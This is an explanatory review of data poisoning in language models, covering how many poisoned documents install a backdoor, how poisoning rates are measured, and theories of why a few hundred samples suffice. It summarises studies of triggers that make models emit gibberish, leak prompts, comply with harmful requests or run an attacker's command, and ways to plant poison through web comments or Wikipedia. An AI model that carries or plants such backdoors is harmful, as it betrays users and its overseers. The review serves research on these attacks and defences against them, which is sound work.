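# How much poisoned data shifts a model, and what attackers and defenders optimise

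## What data poisoning is and what counts as a threshold

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the computers that train it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstration on a deep neural network to 2017, when researchers put digital stickers on training pictures of stop signs and an image classifier learned to misread signs that carried the sticker. Much of the concern has since moved to language models, because their developers gather more text from the public web than anyone could read.

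Published estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs seem hard to reconcile. Some researchers give a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, and others give a fixed number of documents, such as a few hundred. The estimates differ partly because the attacks differ, and partly because researchers use different units and different standards for what counts as a result.

### How a language model learns, and where outsiders' text comes in

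A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer assembles a very large collection of text, called the corpus, splits it into tokens and trains the model on it in batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

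A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a typical sequence: pretraining on 100 billion tokens of web text, then example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practice on computer tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. They poisoned only the web text and kept the data for the later stages clean.

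Anyone can publish on the web, but most of what an outsider writes there never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often planted reader comments would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments without posting anything on live sites. Of these comments, 71.9% remained after the pages were stripped down to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplied together, these figures give an attempt on a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The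 estimate relies on one developer's published filters, and it may overstate the attacker's chances because many sites have protections against automated posting that aren't visible in the archived page.

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often buy this data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less.

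A poison sample is a training example that the attacker has written or altered. The poison count is the number of poison samples in the training set, excluding any that filters removed.

### Backdoors and untriggered poisoning

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other pattern. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a certain string and to write normally otherwise. A trigger can also look ordinary. Hu and colleagues tested one that was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company would type without any help from the attacker.

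Untriggered poisoning aims to change what the model does on ordinary inputs. Graf and colleagues planted short exchanges that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and then tested which brand the model favoured when asked a new question about them. Fendley and colleagues fit such cases into the same formal scheme by giving them an "identity trigger", which leaves the input unchanged.

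For both kinds of attack the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(M(x_i))$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the test inputs (each containing the trigger, if the attack is a backdoor), $M(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $F$ is 1 if that output is what the attacker wanted and 0 if not. Fendley and colleagues also allow values between 0 and 1 for behaviours that come in degrees, such as rudeness.

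The threshold depends on the choice of $F$. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if at least one try produces the attacker's command, because an attacker needs only one. By this measure, their largest model reached 92.7% with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with a rare string of symbols. If every prompt were equally susceptible, those figures would correspond to about one success in 13 tries and one in 290. If some prompts are more susceptible than others, the average success rate per try is higher. A threshold based on the success rate per prompt therefore does not carry over to the success rate per try.

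Clean accuracy measures how a backdoored model behaves when no trigger is present. Researchers often use the term for the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Souly and colleagues use it more narrowly in their experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, where it means the share of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent. They also report near-trigger accuracy, which is the same share for inputs containing a string similar to the trigger. This second measure can reveal a backdoor that responds to the wrong phrase even though the model performs normally on ordinary tasks.

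### Documents, tokens and rates

The poisoning rate is the poison's share of the training set, and it comes in two versions. One divides poison samples by all samples, which is how Fendley and colleagues define it. The other divides poison tokens by all tokens. For $n$ poison samples of average length $\ell$ in a corpus of $T$ tokens, the token version is

$$r = \frac{n\,\ell}{T}.$$

Souly and colleagues used poison documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train their 600-million-parameter model. The same 250 documents therefore make up more than 20 times as large a share of the smaller model's training data.

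The same arithmetic lets us compare other experiments. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and set the poison as a share of those tokens, so their lowest rate meant much more poisoned text for larger models.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Poisoning rate (tokens) | Poison tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 420,000 |
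| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 420,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million parameters, lowest rate | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters, lowest rate | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, highest rate | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million |

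Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, which sounds vanishingly small, is thus slightly more text than the 250 documents.

All these numbers are somewhat inexact. Most of the poison documents in the gibberish experiment open with ordinary text, which is included in the 420,000 tokens. If an attacker plants a 40-word comment on a long web page, the whole page counts as one poison sample, even though nearly all its tokens are clean. The rate also depends on whether poison replaces clean text or is added to it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that keep every clean document and insert the poison into the stream. At 0.1%, this choice hardly changes the rate. In a fine-tuning set of 100 examples, adding 10 poison samples gives a rate of 9.1%, while replacing 10 examples with poison gives 10% and also removes 10 good examples.

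### Effect, success and detection

"How much poison is enough?" has at least three answers for any given attack, because a researcher, an attacker and a defender want to know different things.

The effect threshold is the smallest amount of poison whose effect a researcher can tell apart from the variation between clean training runs. The success threshold is the smallest amount that reaches the attack success rate the attacker has chosen. The detection threshold is the smallest amount that a defender's test finds while wrongly flagging no more than a stated share of clean samples (the false-positive rate). The detection threshold is meaningless without this limit, because a test that flags every document will find even a single poison sample.

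Poisoning can pass the effect threshold and still fail to achieve the attacker's goal. With the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' smallest model produced the attacker's command on 2.1% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Clean models never produced it, so the poison very likely had an effect, but one far too small for an attacker who wanted the command on half of all prompts.

An attack can also succeed without being detected. The model that reached 92.7% scored like its clean counterpart on everything else. Averaged over the attack variants, poisoned models of that size scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, and they never issued the command on an ordinary set of command-line requests. A defender who ran only a capability benchmark would find no detection threshold in the range Hu and colleagues tried. A different test might well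 have one, so a detection threshold must be defined for a specific attack and a specific test.

An attacker can pass the success threshold without affecting the model. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean models already preferred the favoured brand in 51% to 57% of comparisons, so an attacker who set the threshold at 50% would reach it with no poison. For untriggered poisoning, a success rate therefore means little until one subtracts the rate in clean models.

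A defender may find poison even when the attack fails. Souly and colleagues could not install their gibberish backdoor with 100 documents, but anyone who knew the trigger string could have found all 100 with a text search. A real defender seldom knows the trigger and has to use subtler tests on the corpus. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the criterion. Souly and colleagues count it as a success when the trigger raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is token by token, by more than 50. By that criterion, the success threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The effect threshold may be lower, because a rise of 10 would also be an effect if it appeared in every poisoned model and in no clean one.

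Fendley and colleagues complain that the literature uses "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small fraction of the data. Poisoning only a small fraction may help an attacker avoid detection, but it doesn't guarantee it.

### Telling an effect from chance

Two training runs on identical data do not produce identical models if their random seeds differ. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines the parameters' initial values and the order in which the data arrives, both of which affect the trained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, except in two runs of the largest model that visibly went wrong during training. However, by the end of training,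 models that differed only in their seed showed no more than moderate agreement in the options they chose on multiple-choice questions (a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The size of the noise therefore depends on what one measures. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs for an average over ten benchmarks, though those runs shared the first 90% of their training and so probably understate the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to explain. It was also about twice the usual error bar of ±3.4 points, which covers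 only the variation due to which test questions were drawn. Adding test questions shrinks that error bar but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

Attack success rates also vary. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning instruction-tuned models, reports a success rate of 63.7% for one attack, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across three draws of the poisoned examples. The same attack could therefore reach a 60% target with one draw and miss it with another.

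A significance test asks whether chance of this sort could explain a difference. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the poison makes no difference and the scores of poisoned and clean runs come from the same distribution. If so, the labels "poisoned" and "clean" are arbitrary, and one can shuffle them. A permutation test does exactly that: it reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the exact result as

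$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

where $m$ is the number of other arrangements and $b$ the number of those that match or beat the real difference.

With three poisoned and three clean runs, there are only $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to assign the labels. If all three poisoned runs score above all three clean ones, then $b = 0$ and $m = 19$, and the one-sided p-value (which counts only a shift in the direction the attacker wants) is 1/20, or 0.05. A larger difference cannot lower it further. A two-sided test, which counts a shift in either direction, cannot go below 1/10, because swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size. These limits make it harder to find a threshold, because the search involves testing several poisoning rates, and each test should require stronger evidence to offset the extra chances of a false positive. Using four poisoned and four clean runs lowers the one-sided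 minimum to 1/70. Adding only clean runs also helps, since the same clean runs can be reused for every poisoning rate. With three poisoned runs and ten clean ones, the minimum is 1/286.

A t-test gives smaller p-values from the same six runs, but only because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and the Greek results, with two scores close together and one far below, give little reason to trust it.

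Statistical significance is separate from effect size. Hu and colleagues trained three poisoned models per setting at their highest rate but only one clean model of each size. A permutation test on those four runs cannot give a p-value below 1/4. Luck is still not a plausible explanation for 92.7% against zero, because nothing in clean training would lead a model to fetch a script from one particular web address, and the test doesn't take that into account. With hundreds of runs, a shift of a tenth of a point could be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that turn broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, takes a sensible approach. It sets a minimum effect size in advance and, where few rearrangements are possible, uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence.

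Backdoors have an advantage here that untriggered poisoning lacks. A researcher can give the same model the same prompt with and without the trigger, and so each poisoned model supplies most of its own control. For untriggered poisoning the only comparison is with a different training run, and all the variation between seeds gets into the result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos work out what that costs. To detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, one needs about

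$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs on each side. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, that means 11 runs per side for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2.

Graf and colleagues report some even smaller shifts. In their 709-million-parameter model, after clean fine-tuning, the preference for the favoured brand was 1.5, 2.7 and 0.9 points above the clean baseline as the poisoning rate rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, so the highest rate gave the smallest shift. Fine-tuning may erase the effect at that model size, but without more seeds we cannot locate an effect threshold from these three results.

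## Why a backdoor can need a fixed number of examples

Adding clean text to a corpus lowers the poisoning rate, but most of that text contains no evidence about how a model should respond to the trigger. If an attacker picks a string that almost nobody else writes, a model can learn its response to the string almost entirely from the poison samples, and another billion tokens of recipes and news reports barely change that response. This is the simplest explanation for why Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. If the trigger were a common word, adding clean text would also add examples of the word's ordinary use.

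### A toy model of the trigger count

A toy model shows how the two cases are related. It is an illustration and is not fitted to any experiment. Let $k$ be the poison count, and suppose the bad behaviour follows the trigger in every poison sample. Let $m$ be the number of times the trigger appears in clean text with a normal continuation. The prior strength $a$ is the model's initial resistance, expressed as a number of imaginary clean uses. After training, the estimated chance of the bad behaviour when the trigger appears is

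$$p = \frac{k}{k+m+a}.$$

This is the usual Bayesian estimate of a proportion for an observer who starts out expecting normal behaviour. Solving for the poison count gives

$$k = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(m+a),$$

so an attacker who wants a 50% chance needs $k = m + a$.

Take $a = 200$ and a trigger that clean text uses once per billion tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then has 12 clean uses, and the attacker needs 212 poisons. A corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 clean uses, and the attacker needs 460. The corpus has grown almost 22-fold and the poison count has only a little more than doubled, which means the poisoning rate has fallen by a factor of ten. Other frequencies give quite different results:

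| Clean uses of the trigger per billion tokens | Poisons needed, 12 billion tokens | Poisons needed, 260 billion tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | none |
| 1 | 212 | 460 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 320 | 2,800 | 8.8 times |
| 1,000 | 12,200 | 260,200 | 21.3 times |

When $m$ is near zero, the attacker needs a constant number of poisoned examples. When the trigger is common, $m$ is much larger than $a$ and the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus, so the attacker must poison a fixed fraction of it. The change happens at $m = a$. For a trigger used once per billion tokens, that is a corpus of 200 billion tokens. A trigger could therefore behave like a rare one in a small experiment and like a common one in a much larger corpus.

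The toy model is too gradual. With no clean uses, it gives a 33% chance at 100 poisons and 56% at 250, whereas Souly and colleagues' attack went from failure to clear success between those two counts. It also makes rarity the only property of a trigger that matters. Rarity alone would predict that Hu and colleagues' rare string worked better than their file-path trigger, but the file-path trigger worked far better. The toy model has no term for how easily a model connects a particular trigger with a particular behaviour, or for how later training affects that connection.

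### Where the resistance comes from

Two statistical theories of backdoors in classifiers support the claim about rarity. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) analyses the best possible predictor for a mixture of clean and poisoned data. That predictor's output at any input depends on the density of poison samples relative to clean ones, so the backdoor works most easily where clean data are sparse. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) gives bounds for finite training sets and reaches the similar conclusion that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which the density of clean data falls fastest.

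The best possible predictor has no prior, though. Setting $a = 0$ in the toy model leaves $k/(k+m)$, and one poisoned example would be enough for a trigger that clean text never uses. So the fixed count of a few hundred comes entirely from $a$, and it stays fixed only if $a$ doesn't grow with the corpus.

The constant $a$ could grow with the corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* contains a formula of the same shape, although the paper is about the loss of quality on clean data, not backdoors. In its linear model, the estimated weight of each feature has a denominator with three terms: a weighted count of the clean samples with that feature, the number of poison samples with it, and a term from the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The last term corresponds to $a$ and equals the penalty times the number of training samples divided by the number of features.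 If the data grow while the penalty and the number of features stay the same, $a$ grows in proportion to the corpus, and even a trigger that appears in no clean sample needs a fixed rate of poison. If the number of features grows in proportion to the data, $a$ stays constant. Developers usually enlarge model and corpus together, but a parameter of a neural network is not a feature in this sense, so the formula doesn't show whether $a$ stays constant for neural networks.

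Souly and colleagues ran a more direct test on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, or roughly 73 to 298 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, using the same learning rate (the setting that scales how far each update moves the parameters). All three copies learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared within about four batches. Training on four times as much clean text had not made the model noticeably more resistant. But each batch held 1,024 samples, so a difference of a few hundred poisons would have been hard to detect.

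Fine-tuning gave a less consistent result. When the researchers put all the poison at the end, 20 poisoned samples did not install the backdoor, although 20 at the beginning did, and the attacker needed fewer poisoned samples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they guess that the harmless training moves the parameters to a place from which the bad behaviour is harder to learn. In the toy model, this would be a larger $a$.

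When they mixed the poison evenly through the fine-tuning data, the size of the dataset mattered very little. They had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results, and for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, it returned

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole fine-tuning set. For 50% success this gives about 17 poisons at $n = 1{,}000$ and 20 at $n = 100{,}000$. The required count grows as $\log\log n$, which is so slow that no feasible experiment could easily tell it from a constant. For pretraining, the search returned a formula without $n$ in it. The researchers warn that many other functions would fit equally well over the range they tried, so these formulas summarise the data and don't reveal a mechanism.

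### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In the toy model, clean text without the trigger has no effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it helps the attacker. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers also mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

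One explanation uses ridge regression. The number task and the name always occur together in the poison samples, so a model could attribute the German to either, and the ridge penalty favours the task. Clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

A version with two weights, one for the task and one for the trigger, connects this with the toy model. Suppose the penalty is 200 and there are 200 poison samples. With no clean data, the trigger's weight is 1/3, because the two weights split the effect equally. As clean examples of the task accumulate, the trigger's weight rises towards 1/2, which is exactly $k/(k+a)$. Once it is close to 1/2, more clean data make little difference. A pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of text without the trigger, so it is probably already close to this limit, but a small fine-tuning set may not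 be.

A backdoor's strength also depends on the kind of clean data used. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poison in task and format, and that unrelated instruction data weakened it. All clean text counts equally in the poisoning rate, whether it strengthens a backdoor, weakens it or has no effect.

### Trigger strength and feature learning

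*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which a small amount of poison is enough because a neural network can learn its own detector for the trigger. The clean data consist of two equally large classes, each a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions). The two clouds have the same shape and opposite centres. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each of those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger) and relabels them as the other class. Because $\pi$ is a fraction of one class, the poisoning rate for the whole training set is $\pi/2$, but this factor of two doesn't affect the scaling.

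The model is a single "quadratic neuron",

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ determines the predicted class. The first term adds up the input's coordinates with weights $w$. The squared term responds to inputs that lie far out along the direction $u$. Seddik and Seddik compare a model in which $\beta$ is always zero, so that only the linear part can learn, with one in which $u$ is aligned with the trigger and training sets $\beta$. They call the second case feature learning.

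For a trigger at right angles to the difference between the classes, the two scaling laws follow in a few steps. In the linear model, the poison tilts the weights along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score moves by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The attack succeeds when this shift is large enough to cross the boundary between the classes, and the required trigger strength is therefore

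$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

With feature learning, the poison gives $\beta$ a value proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. At a triggered input the squared feature is itself about $\alpha^2$, so the score moves by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker with a hundredth as much poisoned data would need a trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only 3.2 times stronger against the model that learns features.

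The theory also puts a ceiling on attack success. Let $S$ measure how far each class centre is from the midpoint, in units of the spread of the data, so that clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha$ in the same kind of units, and for rare poison with a strong trigger, the attack success rate with feature learning approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^4}{4+\pi\alpha^4}\right).$$

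The last fraction never reaches 1, so the success rate stays below a ceiling of $\Phi\big((1+S^2)/S\big)$. At $S = 1.5$, clean accuracy is 93% and the ceiling is 98.5%. Because $(1+S^2)/S$ is never less than 2, the ceiling is at least 97.7% for every $S$. The ceiling exists because random variation between the two classes leaves a few triggered inputs on the wrong side, however strong the trigger is. Few attackers would care about this ceiling, which is the same with and without feature learning.

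Seddik and Seddik tested the scaling laws on synthetic data and on data modelled on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the main comparison, they measured the average and covariance of two classes in each collection and drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with the same statistics. The fitted slopes were close to the predicted −1/4 and −1/2. This is a good check of the algebra with finite samples, but it provides little evidence about real images because the points were Gaussian by construction. They also found that a neural network that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than the same network with its features frozen.

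They also report that, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the attack on the MNIST data succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 53% and 33%, and with $\alpha = 3$ they were 97% and 28%. In the theory both kinds of model have the same clean accuracy, but the reported accuracies for MNIST are 97% with feature learning and 85% without it. Some of the difference in attack success may therefore come from the feature-learning model being a better classifier.

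Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the constant count that Souly and colleagues observed, but it matches that observation only in part. If the poison count stays the same while the corpus grows 20-fold, $\pi$ falls 20-fold, and the attacker needs a trigger $20^{1/4} \approx 2.1$ times stronger with feature learning, or $20^{1/2} \approx 4.5$ times stronger without it. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every corpus size. With $\alpha$ held constant, the theory requires a constant $\pi$, so the poison count would have to grow in proportion to the corpus, from 250 documents in the small one to 5,000 in the large one.

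The explanation could still hold if larger models represent the same trigger more strongly. The effective strength would have to roughly double between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which is not implausible, but Seddik and Seddik neither derive nor measure such an increase. They also train their model on the exact average loss over the whole distribution, so their theory doesn't include the number of samples. Their experiments covered values of $\pi$ from 0.01 to 0.36, thousands of times higher than the rate in the largest pretraining run.

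The theory differs from the toy model because its clean data always vary along the trigger's direction. A Gaussian cloud spreads out in every direction, so more clean data means more points along that one. In the formulas, a trigger is still more effective in directions where clean data vary little, since a shift of a given size is then large relative to the spread. (The accompanying text states the reverse.) *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a separate theory that also uses Gaussian clouds, likewise finds the direction of least variance the most effective. In that theory, however, attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines, so an attacker can't always make up for having too few poison samples by using a stronger trigger.

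### Spare capacity

A more flexible model could treat triggered inputs as a separate case and classify all other inputs as before. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this idea for binary classifiers. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all outside the clean distribution, to which a type of model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying clean data correctly. It proves that a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the available triggers produce.

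Linear classifiers provide an example of each. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 coordinates and clean data use only 100 of them. The weights on the other 900 don't affect predictions on clean data, so an attacker can put a trigger in one of those coordinates and training can give it whatever weight the backdoor requires. With enough unused dimensions, even a trigger in a random direction works, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. If clean data instead fill a solid region in every dimension, and the dividing plane must pass through a fixed point, any change to the plane misclassifies some clean inputs. The capacity is then zero, and no number of poison samples can install a backdoor without harming clean accuracy.

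Manoj and Blum also show how many poison samples are sufficient. Up to a constant factor, the number is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure, $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky draw of poison samples ruins the attack, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many points a type of model can label in every possible way. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. The proof assumes a learner that fits every training example, poison included. Such a learner needs only enough poison samples to generalise from them to new triggered inputs, and clean examples can't outvote them.

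This theory yields a fixed count more directly than the others discussed here, but it doesn't explain why the count should be about 250. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so the bound rises with model size and would be far too large to be informative for a language model with billions of parameters. This doesn't conflict with a constant count across model sizes, because the bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient but not necessarily required. The theory also assumes a perfect fit, which is doubtful for pretraining, where a model typically sees most documents only once or a few times and ends up far from reproducing them all.

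### Successive steps on poison

None of these theories describes training step by step. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of *sequential gradient steps* on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. A gradient step is the adjustment of the parameters after one batch. The idea came from an experiment in which poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each batch that contained any. When the percentage was higher, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total but slightly fewer steps on them.

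A plausible reason is that all the samples in a batch act on the same version of the model. A second poisoned sample in a batch therefore largely repeats the effect of the first, whereas one in a later batch builds on what the model has already learned. But putting more poison in each batch did reduce the number of steps needed, so the number of steps and the amount of poison per batch both seem to matter, with diminishing returns within a batch.

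In a large corpus, nearly every poisoned document gets its own training step. Pythia's batches contain about 2.1 million tokens, so a 12-billion-token corpus makes about 5,700 batches and a 260-billion-token corpus about 124,000. If an attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents at random, about five pairs should share a batch in the smaller corpus and usually none in the larger. A backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned steps therefore needs a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents.

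The learning rate, which controls the step size, also affects how many poison samples an attacker needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples, they needed 90 poison samples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. So the toy model's $a$ depends on the training recipe as well as the trigger, and a developer who changes the recipe may change the threshold without changing the data.

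Training steps on poisoned data are not enough by themselves. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only their German-derived lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and it never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poison samples, again without clean data, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The hypothesis also holds only if the model retains what it learns from one poisoned example until it sees the next. With 250 poisoned examples, the average gap is 48 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about a billion in the larger, or roughly 23 and 500 batches. If clean training erased a fixed share of the backdoor at every step, the larger corpus would need many more poisoned examples. In one of the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues continued with clean text after five poisoned batches and found that attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of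 the number of steps. At that rate, making the gap 20 times longer reduces attack success only a few times as much as doubling it would, and the backdoor can survive from one poisoned example to the next.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of language models trained to study memorization, gives evidence that dilution can weaken what a model retains. Its developers inserted passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorized a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was easier to extract from a model trained on the smaller corpus. The models could also forget inserted text once it stopped appearing in training. Memorizing a password differs from learning a backdoor, because the password may occur only once, while 250 poison samples all teach the same simple rule. A moderate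 amount of dilution may also have gone unnoticed in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, because the poisoned models ended training with perplexity increases above 200, and the criterion for success was only 50.

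## Pretraining experiments with backdoors

Early experiments on pretraining attacks gave the attacker a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion tokens for every trillion. They considered this realistic because an attacker could poison more than that through Wikipedia alone. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in time for the edits to appear in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, a family of open models, so the attacker would have controlled a little under 0.3% of that corpus.

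The same calculation gives a much smaller share for a later generation of OLMo. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in its corpus, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. Assuming a fixed poisoning rate also made attacks look harder as models grew, because larger models train on larger corpora.

### Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They then post-trained every model to act as an assistant, first by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the pretraining data contained poison.

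The experiments tested three backdoors, along with an attack that needed no trigger and targeted the model's preferences and factual beliefs. One backdoor made the model write gibberish. Another made it repeat its prompt, which can contain a company's confidential instructions. The third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests.

After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones. The repetition backdoor also persisted, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten request did from clean models.

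The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive post-training. A safety classifier found no consistent rise in unsafe answers, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent. This is weak evidence that post-training removes such backdoors, because the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They had trained on about 5% of OLMo's usual data, and the largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

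Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried. They called an attack persistent if the post-trained model differed measurably from a clean one, so these results place the threshold for a measurable difference between 0.0001% and 0.001%. They probably trained only one model per setting, since their planned release contained one for each combination of attack, model size and training stage.

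These experiments couldn't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poisoned data matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.001% was therefore a million tokens at every model size.

### From 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues scaled the corpus with the model to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. Each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size had versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

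The pretraining experiments used a gibberish backdoor because it can be measured in a pretrained model. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests makes little difference until the model has learned to refuse them, so testing one would have required post-training every model.

They measured the backdoor by perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, this is

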